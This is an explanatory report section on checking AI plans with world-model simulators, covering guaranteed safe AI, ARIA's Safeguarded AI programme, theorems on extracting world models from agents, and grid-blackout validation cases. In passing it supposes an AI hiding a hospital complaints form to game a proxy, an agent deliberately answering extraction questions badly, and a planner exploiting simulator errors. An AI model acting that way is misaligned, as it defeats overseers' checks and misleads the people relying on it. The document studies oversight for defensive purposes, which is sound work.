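AI safety proposals call for a simulator because a person can understand every step of a plan without foreseeing its result. Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid proposes 300 switching operations before a storm. An engineer could read each one but couldn't work out in their head whether the whole sequence would cut off a hospital. A simulator could show this before anyone carried out the plan. Reviewers will need this help even more if AI systems come to understand the grid better than the reviewers do.

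The main alternative is to test how the AI system behaves. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. They point out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also consider an automated car that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening. If failures happen at random, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the car's failure rate is still about three per million miles. Even that limit may no longer apply if other drivers get used to automated cars and drive more aggressively around them.

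### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components. The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* tries to prove that the system, or a particular plan, satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least to put a limit on the probability that it doesn't. (This differs from verification in this report's sense, because the verifier checks the AI and not the simulator.)

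A water tank shows how the components fit together. The tank is 10 metres deep and holds 8 metres of water, and an AI system controls the pump that fills it. According to the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 3 centimetres a minute, and the town's use lowers it by 0 to 5 centimetres a minute. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. The AI proposes to run the pump at full speed for an hour. Even if the town uses no water, the level rises by at most 180 centimetres, to 9.8 metres, so the verifier can prove that the plan is safe.

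But the proof applies only to the tank as the world model describes it. If rain can add another centimetre a minute and the model leaves rain out, the level could reach 10.4 metres and the tank would overflow, even though the proof contained no mistake. The same could happen if the gauge read half a metre too low. Real proofs have this weakness too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

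Their definition therefore requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, if possible with a margin. This is hard to achieve because engineers have no test for a mechanism nobody has thought of.

Writing the specification can also be difficult because "harm", unlike overflow, is not easy to define. A measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI system tries to optimise it. For example, a system told to reduce complaints about a hospital could hide the complaints form.

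### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the AI system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it takes existing scientific models seriously enough |
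| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | A model that someone has formally proved to be a sound simplification of the basic laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

A causal model represents what would change if someone intervened, not just which things tend to happen together. A simplification is sound if it never rules out anything that could happen, even if it is vague. For example, "The pump adds at most 3 centimetres a minute" is sound if the pump can't add more. The video simulators in the previous section are at Level 1. The programs written by language models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

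None of the six descriptions requires comparing the model's predictions with measurements. Experts who audit the model may find a mistaken assumption, but not if they all share it. CovidSim's developers understood their program well, but its simulated epidemics grew too slowly at first.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest combining rigorous models of the engineered parts with weaker models of society, and concede that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as a sensor. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to answer some questions, such as whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical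 laws.

The proposed applications vary widely in difficulty. One is translating code between programming languages, whose rules people wrote. Another is an AI system that designs geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate. Its world model would have to predict how the climate responds to interventions nobody has tried.

### Does this only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing tool and supports formal verification as one method among several, but would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

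Other critics argue that a proof about a program doesn't extend to the machine it controls. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software meets its specification, but not that the parachute will open. To prove how a machine will behave in the world, they would also need accurate data on the world's current state, which may be harder to get than the equations that describe how it changes. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine still has to check that the proof describes the machine they bought.

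The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Some researchers want these machines to prove that each sequence is safe for people before making it. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders reply that, instead of simulating a whole human body, it would be enough to check whether any protein the sequence codes for could help a virus enter a human cell, although this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. This check is easier, but a sequence that codes for a toxin or for something that kills crops could still pass. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a machine that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. That guarantee requires much less knowledge of biology, but it doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

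Hatfield-Dodds is right that the burden moves to validation, but moving it can still be worthwhile. Written assumptions are easier for outsiders to challenge, and engineers who have measured the pump and the rainfall once can use the same model to check thousands of plans. Tests of an AI system have to be repeated for each new system. Reusing the model saves less work if new plans keep taking the tank into conditions nobody has measured.

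### Uncertainty, bounds, monitors and narrow tasks

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong at any point during a plan, a plan that the verifier has proved safe is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe. The chance of error grows with the length of the plan. Engineers can estimate that chance from measurements inside the domain of validation, but elsewhere the estimate is largely a judgement.

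They also propose bounding people's behaviour instead of predicting it. The model lists everything people might do, without giving probabilities, and the verifier checks every case. This worked for the tank because a town's water use can't fall below zero. But the verifier also rejects many harmless plans. If the tank starts at 9 metres and the town uses no water, the level reaches 10.8 metres after an hour. The verifier therefore rejects the plan, even if the town always uses about 2 centimetres a minute and the level would reach only 9.6 metres.

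A water company could accept that. It is much less clear how the method would work for an AI system that sends messages to people. Almost every message fails the check if the model allows every possible reaction, and excluding some reactions means making a claim about human psychology that someone has to validate. Defenders of the approach accept that it does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on particular individuals' decisions.

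A monitor can catch some errors in the model while the plan is running. If the water rises by 4 centimetres a minute when the model allows at most 3, the model must be wrong, and a simple backup controller can stop the pump. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup because just switching the AI off may be dangerous, for instance in a moving car. They also suggest approving plans for only a short period at a time. From 9 metres, ten minutes of pumping raises the level to 9.3 metres at most, or 9.4 with the unexpected rain, which leaves plenty of time to react.

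This is probably the most useful of the replies because it helps even when the model is wrong, but it depends on the harm being gradual, reversible and visible to the monitor. Stopping the pump prevents a flood, but stopping a plan after it has sent an email doesn't undo the email. A monitor that checked only the water level would also miss any contamination the plan caused.

The remaining option is to choose a narrow task. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses guards that check an AI's proposed actions by simulating them and, like the critics, argues that a guard is only as good as its model. It therefore considers very simple guards, such as automatic emergency braking, which needs only radar and the equations of a car's motion. Engineers can give strong assurance for a task as limited as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per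 hour. But such a guard brakes hard, sometimes for no reason, and can cause a rear-end collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby would add a gentler middle layer that uses machine learning. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The middle layer might detect only an unidentified obstacle and change lanes early. Nobody could guarantee this, but the layer only has to make emergency braking less frequent.

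Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure some outcome, they say, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This seems right for guarantees, but a precaution can reduce harm without a guarantee, and with fewer assumptions. For example, a £100 spending limit caps what an AI shopping assistant can lose from an account, whatever its plan is.

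### If an AI can carry out dangerous plans, is the world predictable enough?

One of their arguments responds to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably, and to do that it would have to predict the consequences of its actions. So if AI can be that dangerous, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

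An agent that can try again after a failure needs much less foresight than someone who has to approve its plan in advance. Suppose each of 100 houses on a street has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unlocked. A burglar who tries every door has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting into at least one house, without knowing anything about any particular door. A guard who wants to certify that the burglar will fail has to know that all 100 doors are locked.

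The two also need to predict different things. An AI system trying to steal money has to predict whether the transfer will go through, but not whether the bank's customers will be able to pay their rent. It can also choose a plan that relies on the parts of the world it understands best, such as software. The argument shows that an AI can't be reliably dangerous in a world where nothing is predictable, but not that anyone can predict all the harms a reviewer cares about.

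### The model inside the agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make part of the argument more precise in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

An observer can learn a probability from an agent by offering it a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The observer lets the robot choose whether its goal for the next ten pushes is for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. When r is 6, the second goal is more likely to succeed (65 per cent against 35), so a perfect agent chooses it. When r is 7, the first is more likely to succeed (62 per cent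 against 38), so the agent switches. From the switching point, the observer can work out that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More pushes would narrow the range.

In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the observer's estimate. If the agent achieves every goal with up to n steps at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would, then

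|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent is at least 90 per cent as successful as the best possible one on goals of up to 100 steps, the estimate of a 50 per cent probability is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. But if an event happens once in 1,000 times, the estimate could be anything from zero to about one in 175. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent doesn't have to learn every unlikely transition. A reviewer may care most about the unlikely ones, since serious accidents are usually rare.

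They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an agent trained for a single objective contains only partial information about its world. This fits the earlier example of the network that predicted orbits well without learning the law of gravity.

Richens and colleagues think the theorem is good for safety because it offers a way to extract a world model from an agent that knows more than its supervisors, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. In their experiment on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

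That environment has at most 2,000 probabilities to recover, and the observer already knows what the 20 states are. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has far too many states for anyone to ask all the questions or read the answers. The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption rules out irreversible harms, which are the ones that matter most. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two other assumptions, that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. It leaves open what happens if the agent is only good at goals stated in terms of what it can observe.

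Even a readable model would need validation. The guarantee depends on how close the agent comes to the best possible performance, which the observer generally can't calculate without already knowing the probabilities that the method is supposed to reveal. The guarantee would also fail if the agent recognised the questions and deliberately chose badly.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that the requirement is too strong. Under their assumptions, any imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, which suits agents that understand some parts of their world well and others badly. But their procedure is a validation test that checks whether a transition's true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so someone has to supply that probability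 as the referent. They also prove that, outside the certified transitions, a model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour will not match the real world.

Other researchers look inside the agent instead of watching its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a model from the values an agent assigns to its possible actions, but only for agents that learn such values and can see the whole state of their environment. However people obtain the model, a simulator that checks an AI's plans using the AI's own beliefs will repeat any errors in those beliefs. If the AI wrongly believes that a door is locked, the door will be locked in the simulation too.

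### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could work with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

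In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a large part of the plan, which was to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would get the money.

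ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann has since become programme director. In the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she gives a second reason: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

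Neither reason for the change is that accurate world models proved impossible, so the change is not evidence that the critics were right. But ARIA is now starting where the modelling is easiest. Its first priority is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall is software, so people wrote most of the rules that the model has to describe. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including while running on a helicopter with people on board. ARIA says it is starting with cybersecurity because the threat is urgent and results may come sooner.

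For epidemics, the climate and the economy, the thesis has a more cautious goal, which is to make scientific models easier to audit and combine, not to certify an AI that acts on them. Ammann writes that this may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Suppose one part of an epidemic model has 500 infected people entering hospital on a day when another part has only 400 infected people in the whole country. A computer can find that contradiction without any data, but even after it is fixed, the model may still predict half as many patients as the hospitals get.

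## Could such a simulator meet the engineering standards?

A model without contradictions can still be wrong about the world, so a simulator of an AI system's plans needs the same kinds of evidence as any other model. How much evidence engineers could gather depends heavily on the plan. Suppose an AI system proposes two plans. The first is a new operating schedule for a national power grid. It sets which power stations run in each five-minute period, which lines are in service and how much power the country exports, and it relies on more solar power and fewer gas plants than any earlier schedule. The second is a national reform of housing rules that would let owners build four-storey blocks of flats within a kilometre of any railway station. The table compares the two plans on the same criteria.

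| | Grid schedule | Housing reform |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Highest voltage at any power station, and whether one failure could set off others | Rents and the number of new homes after ten years |
| Context of use | The simulation is the main evidence, with automatic protection as a backstop | The simulation is one input to a political decision |
| Verification | Exact solutions for small circuits; the same case in two software packages | A second team writes the program again from its description |
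| Referent | Daily recordings of the same grid, including faults | Past building and rents; reforms in other places |
| Domain of validation | Combinations of plants, power flows and weather that the grid has already experienced | Small or local rule changes, at past interest rates |
| Likely model-form error | Controllers, protection devices and consumers' equipment | Responses of owners, builders, tenants and later governments |
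| Grounds for extrapolation | The laws of circuits hold, and engineers can test components separately | Accounting rules hold, but they reveal little about behaviour |

On NASA's scale for validation, a grid model that matched recordings of its own grid could score 3 or 4, while a housing model that matched reforms in other countries could score no more than 2. The grid model is also easier to verify. For example, ENTSO-E (2024), the association of European grid operators, ran its model of the continental grid in two simulation packages and compared the results. Agreement between the packages is evidence against a mistake in one of them, but not against wrong data about the power stations, because both packages use the same data.

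### The outage of August 1996

Wrong data of this kind have misled grid engineers before. On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four pieces, cutting off about 7.5 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the sequence of events using the industry's standard database, which contained data from individual electricity companies. In the real grid, swings of power between regions grew until lines disconnected, but in the simulation they died away and the grid remained stable. The simulated drop in frequency after the first power-station failures was only 60 per cent of the recorded drop.

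The errors were in what this report calls embedded models, not in the laws of circuits. In the database, a direct-current link to California carried constant power, but the real link's controls had begun to add to the swings. Its large steam turbines raised their output as soon as the frequency fell, although real boilers may take minutes to respond. The database also left out the automatic system that signalled three hydroelectric plants to replace the lost power.

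Kosterev and colleagues corrected these errors and added the voltage controls of several plants, but the simulated grid was still too stable. They then added motors to the model of electricity consumption, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps make up much of the demand on an August Saturday. After this change, the simulation matched the real swings well. Just before the break-up, damping was −7.6 per cent in the real grid and −6.4 per cent in the simulation. Negative damping means that the swings grow.

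This match is weak evidence, as is any fit to data used for tuning. Most of the changes had independent support from the way the equipment worked. The new consumption model had less, since it was introduced specifically to improve the comparison, and only another disturbance could test it.

In response, WECC, the council that coordinates the western grid, began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and fed the results into its models (*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data*, 2015). Engineers there also test the assembled model against real disturbances. One study published by WECC was an attempt to reproduce the key features of three and a half minutes of an actual event.

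### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed because of excessive voltage, and more than 50 million people lost power. The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) call it the first European blackout with this cause.

Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up. Power stations can hold it down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work and is measured in megavars. In the half hour before the collapse, operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to calm swings of power. This worked, but it also lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Solar and wind plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian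 Blackout*, estimate that this reduction alone cut absorption by about 100 megavars.

Next, a transformer near Granada disconnected, which removed 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption. The local voltage rose from about 418 to 424 kilovolts. Other plants disconnected, each raising the voltage further, and the whole system was down 27 seconds after the Granada failure.

A simulator with a correct theory of circuits could still have missed this. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica says that its daily calculations always assumed that every generator obeyed the rules. But the European panel found that several large conventional generators had reached the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The voltage at Granada was well within Spain's 435-kilovolt limit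 for the main grid, so a program that checked only the main grid would have reported no violation. The protection device measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where it was too high.

Another gap was the output of small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, which were too small for the operator to observe. About ten minutes before the collapse, demand on the main grid seemed to rise by 845 megawatts. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes nearly 700 of those megawatts to such generators cutting their output or switching off.

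Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and the power companies, according to a talk by Janusz Bialek of Imperial College London. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) adds that the causes of many disconnections are still unknown. The panel's finding about the generators is better evidence because it comes from 49 experts from many countries, although the panel also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies (Modern Power Systems, *Six months after the Iberian blackout*).

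None of this shows that a simulation run before the blackout gave a wrong answer. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, notes that the investigation reports it examined don't state which combinations of lines and power stations the operator had studied the day before. It did not examine the panel's final report. EPRI also notes that one of two generators chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. A study that assumed both generators would be running could therefore have given the wrong answer even if its model was accurate.

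After the event, the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning machinery would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of Europe. These results are useful for choosing repairs, but like the corrected model of 1996, they come from people who already knew the outcome.

### How far could the new schedule go?

The AI's schedule, with its record share of solar power, would push the grid towards the conditions that caused trouble in Spain. The panel stresses that the blackout was new, but *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British research centre UKERC, argues that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Events six days before the blackout support UKERC's view. EPRI reports that voltages in south-western Spain jumped by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes, passing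 440 kilovolts in places, and that some of the grid's users disconnected.

Such near misses are excellent validation data because they test a model close to the dangerous conditions without a blackout. Ordinary operation also provides data. For example, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions on the morning of 28 April, and engineers could compare the voltage change after each one with a simulator's prediction. The panel wants operators to routinely examine unexpected disconnections and to save a common model of the grid immediately after a major event.

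With such data, and with tests of each type of controller and protection device, a grid simulator could probably meet the standards for a schedule slightly outside past operation. The company could then approach the full schedule in stages, for instance by keeping the gas plants running but idle on the first few sunny days. The evidence will become outdated, however. Bialek observes that software increasingly determines how a grid behaves as power electronics replace heavy rotating machines. If a manufacturer updates the software in its solar inverters, last year's tests of them may no longer apply.

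### The housing reform

For the housing reform, the only reliable theory is the accounting identity that next year's homes equal this year's plus those that builders complete, minus those that owners demolish. That doesn't predict how many owners near stations will want to build. Their past behaviour is a doubtful guide because, as the Lucas critique points out, people may behave differently once the rules change.

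The government could gather better evidence with a trial. Suppose it picks 40 towns and applies the reform in 20 of them, chosen at random. If the change in rents normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' average changes has a standard error of 4 × √(2/20), or about 1.3 points. A true effect of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 200 towns, half of them given the reform, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the trial would usually detect the effect.

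A larger trial still doesn't reproduce a national reform. Suppose builders complete 1,000 extra homes in the trial towns, but 600 fewer in the others because they moved crews to the trial towns. A comparison of the two groups shows a gap of 1,600 homes, while the country has gained only 400. Under a national reform, builders have no unreformed towns to take crews from, so the gain depends on how quickly they can train new ones, which the trial didn't measure. Land prices, migration and the next election raise similar difficulties.

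A housing simulator could therefore earn some credibility for predicting the first year or two in a typical town. But there would be almost no relevant data to check its ten-year predictions of rents across the country against until the ten years had passed.

### How many error-free tests would be enough?

Even a very accurate simulator can be unreliable over a long plan. Suppose each step has a probability of at most ε of going differently from the simulation, given that all the earlier steps went as predicted. A plan of n steps then goes entirely as modelled with a probability of at least

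(1 − ε)ⁿ

In the grid schedule, 1,000 five-minute steps cover about three and a half days. If ε is 0.001, the simulator is right with probability 0.999 at each step, but the guarantee for the whole plan is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Raising that guarantee to 0.99 requires an ε of about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps.

Engineers can use the *rule of three* to estimate how many tests this requires. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN). This falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. N tests without an error therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate of about 3/N. For a bound of 0.00001, N has to be 300,000. If one error occurs, N has to be about 470,000.

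The 300,000 tests have to come from comparable conditions, because a test on a quiet night is little evidence about a sunny noon with few gas plants running. A grid goes through about 105,000 five-minute periods a year. Collecting the data would take just under three years if every period were comparable, but about 285 years if only one in a hundred were. Neighbouring periods also resemble each other, so the number of independent tests is smaller than the number of periods.

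A simulation of the housing reform would be much harder to test. If a step is one year in one of 100 districts, ten years of the reform also make 1,000 steps, but the country produces only 100 test steps a year, so collecting enough would take 3,000 years. Even these steps aren't independent, because all the districts share the same interest rates and government.

Even if the simulator passed the tests, it might still be unreliable for choosing schedules, since an AI system that searches thousands of them may select one precisely because the simulator is wrong about it.

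### When the calculation is too pessimistic

The formula counts every departure from the simulation as a failure, but most departures are harmless. If the simulator predicts 408 kilovolts and the grid reaches 409, the difference doesn't matter. If only one error in a hundred affects the outcome, an overall error rate of 0.001 is good enough, and 3,000 error-free tests would support it. However, the engineer needs separate evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure, and harmful errors may be concentrated in rare conditions that the tests missed.

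Errors can also cancel when forecasts are added together. The housing minister cares about the national total, and if the forecasts for 100 equally large districts had independent errors of 20 per cent, that total would be only about 2 per cent off. Errors shared by all the districts, such as those from a wrong interest rate, would not cancel, just as shared errors remain when several models are averaged.

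In a grid simulation, whether an early error fades or grows depends on feedback. When voltage controls work, they push a small deviation back towards the target, so the error fades. On 28 April 2025, each disconnection raised the voltage and made the next one more likely, so a simulator that missed the first disconnection would have got the rest of the sequence wrong.

The grid company can shorten the plan as well. If it restarts the simulation from fresh measurements every hour, each run covers 12 steps and, with ε at 0.001, has a probability of about 0.99 of going as modelled. Operators then discover errors within the hour, although errors are no rarer over the three and a half days. An hour would have been far too slow for a collapse that took half a minute, and restarting hardly helps with housing, where the effects of a mistake may take years to appear in the data.

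### What can an unvalidated simulator still do?

Few plans will come with 300,000 comparable tests, so reviewers will mostly have to settle for less than a certificate.

The best option for the grid is to validate the components and trust the theory that connects them, but this doesn't replace tests of the whole system. In the 1996 case, only a comparison with the whole grid showed that correcting the controls was not enough. In Spain, the measures against oscillations worked but raised the voltage.

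A planner can also replace doubtful predictions with conservative bounds, as in the water tank example. Suppose a schedule needs 800 megavars of absorption at noon, and the rules require ten plants to provide 100 each. If all of them comply, there are 200 to spare. A planner who counts on only 70 per cent from each plant has 700 and rejects the schedule. Albustami and Taha apply bounds to protection devices with uncertain settings, and their method flags plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion. In their case studies, no plant that the method declared safe disconnected within the short period it covers. They tested it against more detailed simulations, so the result supports their approximations but doesn't validate them against a real grid.

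Bounds are of little use for the housing reform. If the new rules allow two million flats, owners might build anywhere from none to two million, and a minister can't plan schools or sewers from a range that wide.

Like the video simulator for robots, a simulator of plans may rank them correctly even when its forecasts are wrong, provided that its errors are similar for each plan. Suppose its errors in predicting the peak voltages of two schedules each have a standard deviation of 10 kilovolts, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The error in the predicted difference then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 4.5 kilovolts, compared with about 14 if the errors were independent. Ranking works best for similar plans, such as two housing reforms that differ only in the permitted building height. It is much less reliable for comparing a building reform with a rent subsidy,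 because the errors in the two forecasts will have different causes. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the better schedule stays within the voltage limit.

The most dependable use of such a simulator is to look for faults, because people can confirm a fault without trusting the simulator. If it predicts that reconnecting five lines at once will overload a transformer, engineers can check the prediction with a separate calculation or by reconnecting one line and measuring. If simulated landlords find a loophole in the housing reform, a lawyer can check it by reading the clause.

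A clean result is less informative than an alarm. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault, and the simulator detects 60 per cent of such faults but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound plans. When it raises an alarm, the chance of a serious fault is 57 per cent, which justifies an investigation. When it finds nothing, the chance falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. That reduction is useful for a test that takes few resources, but the remaining risk would be too high for a national grid. The 60 per cent detection rate is also an estimate from known faults, and the simulator would detect none of the faults caused by a mechanism that the model leaves out.
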